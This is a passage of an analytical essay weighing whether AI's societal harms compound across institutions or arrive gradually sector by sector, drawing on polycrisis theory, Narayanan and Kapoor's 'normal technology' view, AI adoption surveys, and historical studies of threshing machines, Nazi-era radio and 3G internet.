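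The definition of polycrisis also assumes too much. Lawrence and colleagues require the entangled crises to cause harms different from, and usually greater than, those they would cause separately. Bartha (2026), in *Hosting is not capturing*, likewise uses interaction to distinguish a polycrisis from an accumulation of troubles. The distinction is useful, but calling the present situation a polycrisis then assumes an interaction that somebody still has to demonstrate. Lawrence and colleagues believe the world is in one, but concede that exactly how its crises are connected "remains unclear". The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) recommends drawing the stresses, triggers and crises on a timeline, which at least requires an analyst to name each supposed link.

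### Government as a loop

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives a more specific account of the damage to institutions. It treats government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens vote, protest, complain and comment on proposals. In the processing stage, institutions weigh this input and make decisions. In the feedback stage, they publish those decisions with reasons, which citizens can challenge and use when they next take part.

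AI can break the loop even if nothing it produces is harmful in itself. Officials may, for example, treat a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares about an issue, which stops working when anyone can produce such a letter without effort. The draft describes seven failure modes:

| Where it acts | Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public beliefs | Belief homogenisation | People who rely on similar models frame issues in similar ways |
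| Public beliefs | Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants harden the views their users already hold |
| Processing | Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read |
| Processing | Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes much cheaper to make than to check |
| Accountability | Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision |
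| Accountability | Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also get its developer's values |
| All stages | Power concentration | Institutions come to depend less on citizens and more on AI companies |

Most of the evidence covers one failure mode at a time. In a study of 900 people that the draft cites, giving GPT-4 access to personal details raised the odds of agreement with its arguments by over 80 per cent compared with arguments that weren't personalised. That supports a worry about personalised persuasion, but it doesn't show what happens when an overloaded agency also faces such persuasion.

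The main argument for compounding concerns the concentration of power. States have historically needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and have made concessions to get their cooperation. When one source of citizens' leverage weakened, others could compensate. If the rich captured the government, for example, the threat of unrest could push it back toward serving citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI could weaken citizens' economic, ideological, political and military leverage at once, leaving no source strong enough to make up for the others.

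This is an argument about redundancy. Suppose any one of four checks is enough to restrain a government. Losing three does no harm, but losing the fourth as well leaves the government unrestrained. As with the three loads of 4, the combined harm is greater than the sum of the harms from each loss alone, even if no failure causes another. The draft also makes the stronger claim that losses in one area cause losses in others, because wealth buys political influence and surveillance makes it harder to organise against the wealthy.

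Its evidence for the general mechanism is that states that live on oil revenue and don't need to tax broadly tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This suggests that economic leverage matters. It also suggests that real checks are probably only partial substitutes for one another, since these states would be as accountable as others if their remaining checks fully made up for the lost leverage. The damage from AI would then begin earlier and build more gradually than in the four-check example.

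Gradual disempowerment, an idea from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes the same process on a larger scale. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' summary, people lose their collective ability to shape events as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. They present their own failure modes as the specific mechanisms behind this loss, and say it can happen without AI completely replacing human labour.

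Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a faster version, in which human-level AI concentrates the economy in a few companies, breaks democratic institutions and causes human productivity to collapse. Productivity could collapse because people who expect to lose to machines may stop investing in skills, which makes them easier to replace and so gives elites less reason to pay for public education. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad.

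### Objections to the accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh raises and answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, and cites how quickly Covid-19 grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most institutions kept working or reopened.

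The second objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effects of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies work and gives governments a reason to monitor the connections between sectors. She proposes a network of oversight bodies that share data, somewhat like financial regulators watching for systemic risk. The proposal is reasonable, but a realistic model may not help anyone predict the combined effects.

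The 2040 scenario also shows at most that a collapse is possible. If it takes six steps, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole sequence is about 1.6 per cent. Kasirzadeh's defenders could fairly answer that she offers the scenario as a thought experiment, and that many other sequences could also end in collapse. An estimate of the total probability of collapse would have to include them all. Her claim that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one doesn't establish how likely either is, because the probability of a decisive catastrophe is itself in dispute.

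The unspecified thresholds are a bigger difficulty. If society gets through another decade of disruptions, a supporter of the view can always say society hasn't reached the threshold yet. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that she leaves the threshold values to later work, and suggests finding them through risk assessment, historical precedent, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. She also calls for simulations that researchers can check against historical data.

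Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues have a similar but narrower plan to simulate a public comment system with AI agents and find the volume of comments at which officials can no longer pick out the useful ones. They accept that simulated citizens inherit the biases of their underlying models, so the results would need checking against real agencies. An agency seems a better place to start than civilisation as a whole, because its workload is measurable and the evidence can survive its failure.

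Probably the most important objection is that institutions recover between shocks. Suppose the institution that fails at a load of 10 faces a new stress of 4 every year. If half the existing load disappears before each new stress, the load goes from 4 to 6 to 7 to 7.5 and never passes 8. If the stresses are the same but recovery is slower, so that only a quarter of the load disappears each time, it goes from 4 to 7 to 9.25 to about 10.9, and the institution fails in the fourth year.

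Kasirzadeh's zigzag path includes recoveries, but she assumes that they fall short and that the capacity for self-correction declines. Homer-Dixon and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. Societies in past crises could draw on resources from places the crisis hadn't reached, and a global crisis leaves fewer such places. The same would apply to a court that normally borrows judges from the next district, if the same technology had overloaded both districts.

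Supporters of the normal-technology view, who expect AI to spread slowly, think there will be plenty of time to recover. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that institutions eventually adapted to printing and the internet, but reply that AI may give them years rather than decades to adapt. They add that the gains from AI may go to a few companies and weaken the political organisations that would have to push for reform, which would slow recovery when societies need it most. But this second reply assumes a loop in which the damage weakens the response to it, and whether such a loop exists is a large part of the dispute.

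Their own draft contains an encouraging counterexample. In 2024, deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading on social media in Taiwan. The government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online groups, which backed measures such as holding platforms liable for the advertisements. A law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year. Other causes may explain some of that fall, and Taiwan was dealing with one well-defined problem. On the compounding view, a government facing five such problems at once would handle each worse.

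## The view that impacts arrive gradually and sector by sector

Slow change gives an institution time to recover from one stress before the next arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will bring slow change. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

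This view combines two separate claims. The first is that impacts are gradual, meaning that they build up over many years. The second is that they are independent, meaning that the timing and severity of harm in one sector don't depend on what is happening in others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that impacts are gradual. The assumption of independence comes largely from the way governments divide up their work.

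### Why each stage is slow

A new AI model can change a hospital only after somebody has turned it into a product and the staff have learned to use it, and often only after the hospital's organisation or the law has changed too. Narayanan and Kapoor call the development of new methods invention and the development of products innovation. Adoption is the decision to use a product, the first step in its diffusion. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, divides the process into four stages:

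| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

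Self-driving cars show how slow the product stage can be. They improve through a loop in which better software allows more driving, which produces better data. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned through a similar loop in a few hours, by playing against itself. The process took over two decades for self-driving cars because each round could add only as much driving as was safe.

Early adoption is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment.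 Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

The stages also affect one another. Developers need experience from real use to improve their products, so slow adoption delays innovation as well.

On this view, a better model doesn't bring large effects much closer if the later stages are the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) tells readers not to become more sympathetic to the view because GPT-5 disappointed them, or less sympathetic because of some future breakthrough. This advice is consistent with the view, but it means that the evidence to settle the dispute has to come from how people and organisations use AI, not from benchmark scores.

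### The electric factory

The main historical evidence for this view is the slow switch from steam to electricity. A steam-powered factory had a single huge engine that turned a steel shaft running the length of the building, as the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains. Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery a couple of years later.

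In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, according to the economic historian David (1990). Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent. Devine (1983) puts electric motors' share of factory power at about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

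Higher productivity came even later, because it depended on redesigned factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links a marked acceleration in American manufacturing after the First World War to these factories.

But electrification sped up after a slow start. The share of electric motors grew by at most a third of a percentage point a year in the first 15 years, then by more than two points a year in the next 20. Devine calls the change "perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use". Anyone who extrapolated from the pace up to 1899 would have badly underestimated later growth, so a slow start for AI would be weak evidence that institutions have decades to prepare.

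### Time to adapt, and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think slowness helps because AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a company develops it. A more capable model affects society through a long chain of causes, and people can intervene at many points along it. For example, automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. New curbs followed, such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far.

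Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, since nobody can foresee most of the effects. They draw on Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which try to deal with harm in advance, and liability and resilience, which deal with harm that has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. They think liability works better, but proving what caused the harm can be difficult.

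Resilience still requires preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals include early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. They also favour competition among AI developers, including companies that release their models openly, although they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a leaked model would then be a much more sudden shock.

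The essay presented resilience mainly as protection against possible catastrophes. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they should have been clearer that resilience also has an important role in "dealing with more ...". This correction matters here because lost public trust, rising inequality and a weaker press wear institutions down without any single disaster.

The essay also describes AI as an amplifier of existing instabilities, so it partly agrees with the amplification view. Narayanan and Kapoor also see some overlap with Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but they think such risks are unlikely to be existential and say her account depends too much on cyberattackers and similar threats.

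Institutions do not always use the time they have to adapt. Robodebt ran for about four years despite repeated warnings. The guide itself gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of failing to modernise are obvious and enormous. The essay adds that regulators were slow to act on social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms cause. Slow diffusion therefore supports optimism only about institutions that notice a problem and can act on it.

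### Gradual change can still spread between sectors

Suppose a new technology makes a court and a benefits office each one week slower every year. If neither affects the other, each will be 20 weeks slower after 20 years.

Now suppose the delays spill over. People who wait too long for benefits go to court, and people who wait too long for a ruling stay on benefits. Each week of existing delay in one institution adds a tenth of a week a year to the delay in the other. The delay in each institution then grows as follows:

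| Years | Added delay without spillover (weeks) | Added delay with spillover (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 57.3 |

Both paths are gradual. After five years the delays differ by about a week, which normal variation in the caseload could easily hide, but after 20 years one delay is almost three times as long as the other. So gradual impacts don't have to be independent, and a decade of mild problems would not rule out spillovers.

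Independent impacts can also be sudden. If a new tool made it easy to fake experimental results, scientific journals could be in serious trouble within months while the courts carried on as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to claiming that sectors are independent of one another when they write that AI arms races "are sector specific" and that powerful AI will affect different sectors at different times. But the passage on arms races is about where competition undermines safety and who should regulate it. A difference in timing also doesn't prevent trouble in one sector from spreading to another, although it does leave some sectors free to help the rest.

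Other parts of their work count against independence. The essay warns that many applications may share the weaknesses of one model, and the guide says that a technology's social effects emerge from complex interactions between the technology and people.

Even whether sectors will be affected at different times is uncertain. In the case of electricity, David and Wright describe a broad surge in manufacturing productivity, with productivity growing faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. This was a benefit, not a stress, but it shows that a technology can spread slowly for decades and then affect most industries at about the same time. The same could happen with AI if adoption in many sectors depends on the same thing, such as more reliable software or a change in the law.

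### Regulators and risk registers

Governments mostly deal with technology one sector at a time. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, including those that use AI, and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates drones.

Regulators need to know the industry they oversee well, and they need powers that companies take seriously. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. Cruise lost its licence, which helps explain why it fell behind. A single regulator for all uses of AI would have to judge cars, medical devices and court software, and would probably judge some of them badly. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators, ideally in competition.

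Risk registers, which list the hazards an organisation faces, make a similar simplification. In a common format, each hazard gets one score for likelihood and another for impact, and the product of the two is its priority. Each hazard also has an owner, who is accountable for it.

Scoring each hazard alone keeps the work manageable. A register of 20 hazards has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Hardly any organisation has data on how the hazards in most of these combinations would interact, so people scoring every combination would mostly be guessing.

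The method can also give the right answer. Suppose two hazards each strike in one year out of ten, and either one alone does 10 units of harm. The register gives each an expected harm of 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. The true average depends on how often the hazards coincide and how much harm they do together, as the table shows.

| | Harms add up (20 units together) | Harms compound (100 units together) |
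|---|---|---|
| Hazards strike independently | 2 | 2.8 |
| Hazards always strike together | 2 | 10 |

If the harms add up, the register's total is correct even when the hazards have a common cause. But the common cause makes a year with 20 units of harm ten times as frequent, which matters to a planner who cares about the worst years. If the harms compound, the register's total is too low, and a common cause increases the error from moderate to fivefold.

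A general-purpose technology is a plausible common cause of many hazards on a government's register. The risk in the present arrangement is that no one is responsible for the links between hazards, even though each hazard has an owner. The government could keep the register and its separate regulators, but ask each owner which other hazards the same technology might set off, and then study the few pairs that look dangerous.

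### Slow firms and a fast-growing public

The latest figures on AI use can support either side. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 18 per cent said yes at the end of 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*), and the share was 22 per cent by the end of July 2026 (Tran, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*).

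That looks slow beside the growth of ChatGPT. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that the chatbot has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. An OpenAI product lead told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, that the number had risen from 1 billion in two months.

These figures are compatible because they count different things. The Census figure is a share of American firms, so a shop with three staff counts as much as a bank with 50,000. OpenAI's figure covers people anywhere in the world who use ChatGPT at least once a week for any purpose, and it comes from the company itself. Even surveys of American workplaces give very different results, as Allen's comparison for late 2025 shows:

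| What the survey measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Share of the workforce at firms that use AI | 78% |

Firm size explains much of the difference. About 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Fewer than 1 per cent have 250 or more, but those firms employ over half of all workers and are the most likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that, in the Census data to early October 2026, 40.7 per cent of firms of that size used AI, compared with between 21 and 24 per cent of firms with under 50 employees.

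The trend is harder to interpret than the level. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function. Among the largest firms, the share reporting use rose from around 12 per cent in September 2025 to around 30 per cent the following February, but the new wording probably accounts for much of that jump. Because of an executive order, the survey has used the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" since 19 October 2026, which may disrupt the series again.

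Most firms that use AI don't seem to use it much. Tran reports that in a February 2026 Census survey, about half of them appeared not to use it for any specified task. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this for a technology that organisations have bought but not yet reorganised around. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* cites survey evidence that generative AI is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s.

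Narayanan and Kapoor distrust user counts like OpenAI's. In their guide, they write that "deployment is not diffusion" and note that, almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Another of their examples is outdated. They argued that ChatGPT's rapid early growth soon slowed, because it took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, but it has since added 200 million in two months.

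Hours of use and changes to the workplace are the right things to measure for productivity and jobs, but they can be very misleading about the strain on public institutions. In a town with 100,000 adults, half of whom work 1,500 hours a year, the planning office might receive 1,000 objections a year. If one adult in a hundred spent half an hour with a chatbot writing an objection they would not otherwise have sent, the office's workload would double. That chatbot use would total 500 hours, less than 0.001 per cent of the town's working hours.

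Factory owners had to rebuild their factories before electricity did them much good. A planning office would similarly have to reorganize its work to handle twice as many objections with the same staff, but residents can use a new technology to file objections without reorganizing anything. Of Narayanan's stages, the public needs only early adoption, while the office needs adaptation, which is usually slower. Slow diffusion within institutions can therefore add to the strain on them when their users adopt the technology quickly.

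This kind of strain depends on how many submissions each office receives compared with how many it can handle. The number of people who use AI matters more here than the share of firms that do, but even 1.2 billion weekly users are not evidence that any office has more work, because most of them may never write to a court or a planning office.

### Is AI a different kind of technology?

Critics argue that the comparison with electricity assumes what Narayanan and Kapoor need to show. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology itself. Earlier technologies helped people carry out their ideas, but AI can do some of the thinking, so the post argues that it may belong in a new category. Even if electricity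 took decades to change factories, a technology that replaces the people who run them might not take as long.

The post also argues that smartphones and social media, which spread in years rather than decades, would be a better comparison than the personal computer. It criticises two of the essay's predictions: that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. It argues that events have already refuted both or soon will. On jobs, though, it says Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

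Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. The project expects this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that today's estimates of what AI can't do will be worthless.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system. Even with a better design, a company still needs permission to test drugs on people, a legislature still has to agree to change the law, and a hospital's staff still have to learn new routines. They also cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides include a projection that the profession will grow for decades, and he doubts that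 this is because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill.

This reply is good for heavily regulated work but weaker for work that needs no permission. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and new evidence could most easily overturn this part of their answer. In a footnote to the guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

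They also call their thesis almost tautological for readers who already share their assumptions, which raises the question of what would count against it. The essay offers one reasonable test, the speed of adoption, which they say will remain a key measure. They report that they had not seen rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. If hospitals, courts or banks handed over important decisions to AI within a year or two, without first reorganising their work, the claim that impacts are gradual would be in serious doubt.

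## Whether prior weakness makes the damage worse

If a technology amplifies existing fragilities, it should do more harm where conditions were already bad, whether it spreads in years or in decades. To test this, a researcher needs a technology that reached some places but not others, preferably for reasons unrelated to their condition, and a measure of that condition from before the technology arrived. Economists have studied three cases that come close to meeting these requirements: threshing machines in England around 1830, radio in Germany around 1933, and mobile internet in 116 countries after 2008.

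Prior conditions changed the technology's effect in all three studies. But the studies measure riots, votes and trust, which are only indirect measures of how well an institution performs, and trust may have fallen partly because people learned the truth about their governments.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers used to spend much of the winter threshing, or beating the harvested crop with a flail to separate the grain from the husks. This work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Horse-powered versions made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered versions about ten times. Early machines were expensive and unreliable, so they spread slowly until about 1810.

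The Swing riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties. They were named after "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. Rioters committed more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities before the army restored order.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm with one was for sale or to let, and added the machines recorded in official surveys of farming. They then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of the parishes without a known machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with one. After adjustments for population, farm employment, distance from the first riot and other differences,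 each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This comparison could be wrong in either direction. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided the machines, which would hide part of the effect, or something else about a parish may have led to both machines and riots, which would exaggerate it. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a reason to buy a machine that was unrelated to unrest, and chose soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through the machines, one machine led to about 6.4 more riots (0.218 divided by 0.034).

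That is more than 16 times the simple estimate, which is too large to take literally. Much of the gap probably comes from machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the records include roughly one machine in nine, each machine caused about 0.7 riots, a ninth of the larger estimate. This correction is crude, but the effect remains large.

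The strongest doubt about the main result is that soil may have affected riots in some other way. For example, wheat-growing areas might have had their own grievances. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to spending on poor relief, population density, occupations and the share of land under cereals. It was also unrelated to unrest before 1830, but this is only partly reassuring because earlier unrest was rare. They searched newspapers and found an average of 0.067 incidents per parish over the seven decades before the riots, so a grievance that led to unrest only in very bad years would barely appear in the earlier data. 1830 was a bad year, with a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

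### Enclosure and the chance to leave

The evidence for amplification comes from splitting the parishes into halves. Caprettini and Voth first split them by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the closer half, where a labourer who lost winter work had a better chance of finding a job in town.

They also divided the parishes by enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms. Many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons, and those who lost that income depended almost entirely on wages when the machines came. The link between machines and riots was strong where landowners had enclosed a lot of land by 1820, and much weaker elsewhere.

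Both results fit the amplification equation, with access to common land and to other jobs serving as slack. But they are much less secure than the main result, and Caprettini and Voth call them "suggestive". Within each half of the sample, soil predicts machines too weakly to be useful, so Caprettini and Voth had to return to the simple comparison, which has the biases they had used soil to avoid.

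One of those biases could produce the pattern without any amplification. When records miss many machines more or less at random, the estimated link shrinks toward zero. If local newspapers carried fewer farm advertisements in one half of the country, the estimated link would be weaker there even if every machine caused the same amount of trouble.

The comparison also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. Suppose machines double the number of riots everywhere, from 0.2 to 0.4 in a parish near the towns and from 0.6 to 1.2 in a remote one. The increase near the towns is then a third of the increase elsewhere, as in the study, but the proportional effect is the same. This might satisfy somebody who believes that machines amplified existing discontent, but somebody asking whether remote parishes were more sensitive to machines would first want to see the two halves'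 riot rates without machines.

Enclosure may also reflect greater exposure to the technology rather than fragility. Enclosed parishes probably had more large farms with hired labour, so one machine could have put more people out of work there. If so, each lost job may have caused no more unrest than elsewhere. The enclosure figures also cover whole registration districts, so they can't show differences between parishes within a district.

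In a research highlight from the American Economic Association, Voth concludes that technological change makes welfare systems more important. England had a welfare system, the Poor Laws, which was under increasing strain. Voth's conclusion is sensible, but Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to account for discontent with the Poor Laws, so their results don't show whether parishes with better relief had fewer riots.

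### Radio before and after Hitler took power

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, studied radio, whose owners changed political sides. They compared places with better and worse reception, using signal strength predicted from the transmitters and the surrounding terrain. A hill between a town and a transmitter weakens the signal but probably has little to do with the town's politics.

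From 1929, the democratic Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured it on the radio, and Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same transmitters broadcast Nazi propaganda during the campaign for the 5 March election, and radio increased the Nazi vote. In the following years, radio helped the party recruit members and incited ordinary Germans to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities.

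The reversal makes the result more convincing. If the result arose only because places with good reception were richer or more urban, the effect of that difference would have had to reverse within a few weeks. The main doubt is that the Nazis also gained control of the police and arrested their opponents in those weeks. If they did this more thoroughly in well-connected places, repression would account for some of radio's apparent effect in March 1933.

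Prior conditions mattered most for the antisemitic broadcasts. Adena and colleagues used historical measures of antisemitism, including attacks on Jews at the time of the Black Death, which radio can't have influenced. The broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had historically been high, and they backfired where it had been low. In the amplification equation, b is therefore negative and d is positive.

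This strongly supports Agre's idea that a technology amplifies existing forces, but it is weaker support for a claim about fragile institutions, because antisemitism among listeners doesn't directly measure the condition of a court or a parliament.

The result on elections comes closest to being about an institution, and the important condition there was who controlled the broadcasts. The government's influence over radio helped protect German democracy in 1930 and helped destroy it in 1933. An analyst assessing the Weimar Republic in 1930 might well have listed that influence as a strength. This is a serious problem for scoring fragility in advance, because a score is only as good as its assumptions about who will later be in charge.

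### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The third and largest case is the spread of 3G, the first generation of mobile networks that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on a phone. Active mobile broadband subscriptions worldwide rose from 4 per 100 people in 2007 to 70 by 2018. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions from 2008 to 2017. Gallup asked people whether they had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in the government.

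Some regions got 3G years before others, so Guriev and colleagues compared changes in opinion where coverage grew quickly with changes where it grew slowly, adjusting for incomes, unemployment and personal characteristics. Going from no coverage to full coverage reduced confidence in the national government by 6.3 percentage points. In the average region, coverage grew by 39 per cent of the population over the decade, which implies a fall of 2.5 points, compared with an average confidence level of 51 per cent. Among rural residents, the fall was 3.5 points. The decade's growth in 3G lowered a combined measure of approval about as much as a 2.2-point rise in the unemployment rate.

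Phone companies might have expanded fastest in regions that were already turning against the government, but several checks count against this:

- Coverage in the following year did not predict opinion in the current one, in a comparison of regions within the same country.
- The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, had no negative effect and may have raised approval slightly.
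- In 452 regions, coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in a single year, and approval fell just after the jump.
- Lightning damages network equipment and slows its spread, and estimates based only on the differences in coverage that lightning explains were somewhat larger than the main ones.

The main remaining doubt is that approval may have been falling slightly before 3G arrived. Guriev and colleagues calculate that their study of sudden jumps in 3G coverage would reliably detect an earlier trend only if approval was changing each year by at least half the estimated effect of 3G. A slower decline could have gone undetected and still explain part of the result. Also, of the 452 regions that had a jump, only 219, in 36 countries, had surveys from both before and after it.

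3G reduced approval of the government only in countries that didn't censor the internet, and among those countries approval fell further where the government controlled the traditional media. Guriev and colleagues also found that in the few least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G made people think better of their government.

These results appear to fit the amplification pattern only in part. 3G helped sound governments and hurt corrupt ones, as the pattern predicts, but it did not lower approval of governments that censor the internet. Such governments are usually hard to hold to account, which most people would count as a weakness. 3G increased internet use in those countries too, so the networks were reaching people but presumably carried less criticism. Some people there may also have hidden their doubts from Gallup's interviewers.

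### Amplified or revealed

A technology amplifies an institution's weakness if it makes the institution perform worse, and merely reveals it if performance stays the same but more people learn of the weakness. The two are easy to confuse when public opinion is the only measure of harm.

Suppose half of the public approves of each of two governments. If people knew all the facts, 60 per cent would approve of the honest government and 20 per cent of the corrupt one. Mobile internet moves opinion a quarter of the way toward those levels:

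| | Approval before | Approval if fully informed | Approval after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest government | 50% | 60% | 52.5% | +2.5 points |
| Corrupt government | 50% | 20% | 42.5% | −7.5 points |

Neither government has changed its behavior, and the public is better informed about both. But if a researcher counts lost approval as harm and corruption as fragility, d is positive, as it would be under amplification.

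Guriev and colleagues favour this interpretation and have good evidence for it. They used an index of actual corruption incidents that outside experts compiled for investors, so it doesn't depend on public opinion. When incidents occurred, perceived corruption rose more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. It also rose more in regions with 3G after the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. 3G strengthened the link between actual and perceived corruption more in countries with relatively little corruption, presumably because a scandal is bigger news where scandals are rare. If 3G simply made bad governments look worse, the link should have strengthened most in the most corrupt countries.

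A result about the police supports the same conclusion. 3G had no effect on confidence in the local police, whom people can judge from their own experience. If smartphones had just made everybody more cynical about authority, confidence in the police should have fallen too.

But accurate news can't be the whole explanation. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test how much false stories contributed, but they describe how Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 presidential campaign in Brazil spread false claims on WhatsApp. In their study of 102 elections in 33 European democracies, the growth of 3G in an average region over the decade lowered the incumbent party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only learned that their government was corrupt, at least some would presumably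 have switched to those other parties.

Lower trust in a corrupt government can lead to reform if voters then elect somebody better, so it is not a harm in itself. It damages institutions if people respond by evading taxes or refusing to testify in court. To claim that 3G caused such damage, a researcher would have to measure tax receipts or abandoned trials as well as opinion. If the corruption existed before 3G, the remedy is to reduce it, and restricting the internet would only hide it.

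Threshing machines did new harm to labourers who already knew they were poor, so the idea that the machines only revealed existing poverty is a poor explanation of the Swing riots. The machines replaced winter work and, as one would expect, unemployment rose more between summer and winter in places where they had spread.

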